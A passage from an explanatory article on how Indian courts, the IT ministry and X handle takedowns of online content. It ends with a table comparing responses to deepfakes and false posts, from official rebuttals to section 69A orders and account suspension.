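The Supreme Court has given mixed hints about how it views the removal of online content. In September it rejected a plea to have "anti-national" content identified and blocked (Hindustan Times, *SC rejects plea for identifying, removing, blocking anti-national content on social media*, 2026). In October it said it expected "much more" from Sahyog than the portal could yet do (Hindustan Times, *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material*, 2026). But the October case was about child sexual abuse material, which hardly anyone objects to removing quickly, so it is a poor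 guide to how the court will treat political posts.

New disputes over takedowns continue to arise. In November the Delhi High Court was due to hear a challenge by the digital rights group SFLC.in to two notices, apparently from the Delhi police, that sought the removal of posts and the group's X account (Webindia123's *Delhi HC to hear SFLC's plea challenging takedown notices* (2026)).

The government has made one useful concession. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that the IT ministry had advised platforms to show affected users the notice, including the action taken and the alleged violation. Someone like Gupta could then at least know what to contest, but the advice does not cover section 69A orders, which are the most secretive.

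The new transparency advice is also not binding, at least for now. In August an official said the ministry might bring in a rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Such a rule would strengthen the transparency advice, but it would also strengthen any future advisory about what platforms should remove.

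### Comparing the measures

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because neither the government nor X publishes the data needed to measure them.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Risk of wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rebuttal | Hours at best | Mainly the units' followers and news readers | None |
| Community Note | Slow, and often never appears | Later viewers, and people who interacted with the post | None |
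| Complaint by the person faked | 2 hours after the complaint | Viewers of that post | Fairly low |
| Notice under section 79 | 3 hours after the notice | Usually viewers in India | High |
| Section 69A order | Very fast in an emergency | Viewers in India | High, and hard for outsiders to see |
| Labelling rules | Before posting, if users are honest | Viewers of labelled posts | Low for the label itself |
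| Suspension by the platform | Unpredictable | Everyone, worldwide | Moderate |

The best response to a deepfake of a named officer is probably a complaint from that officer with a link to the original recording. It is fast and narrow, and anyone can check afterwards whether the complaint was justified. Suspension is better suited to a network of false personas, because the accounts break the rules by deceiving people about who is posting, so X doesn't have to decide whether each opinion is acceptable.

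Official removal is hardest to justify for reports of police violence at protests, because the police are the accused and a true report of a shooting would look much like a false one for the first three hours. However, a false report could get people killed.
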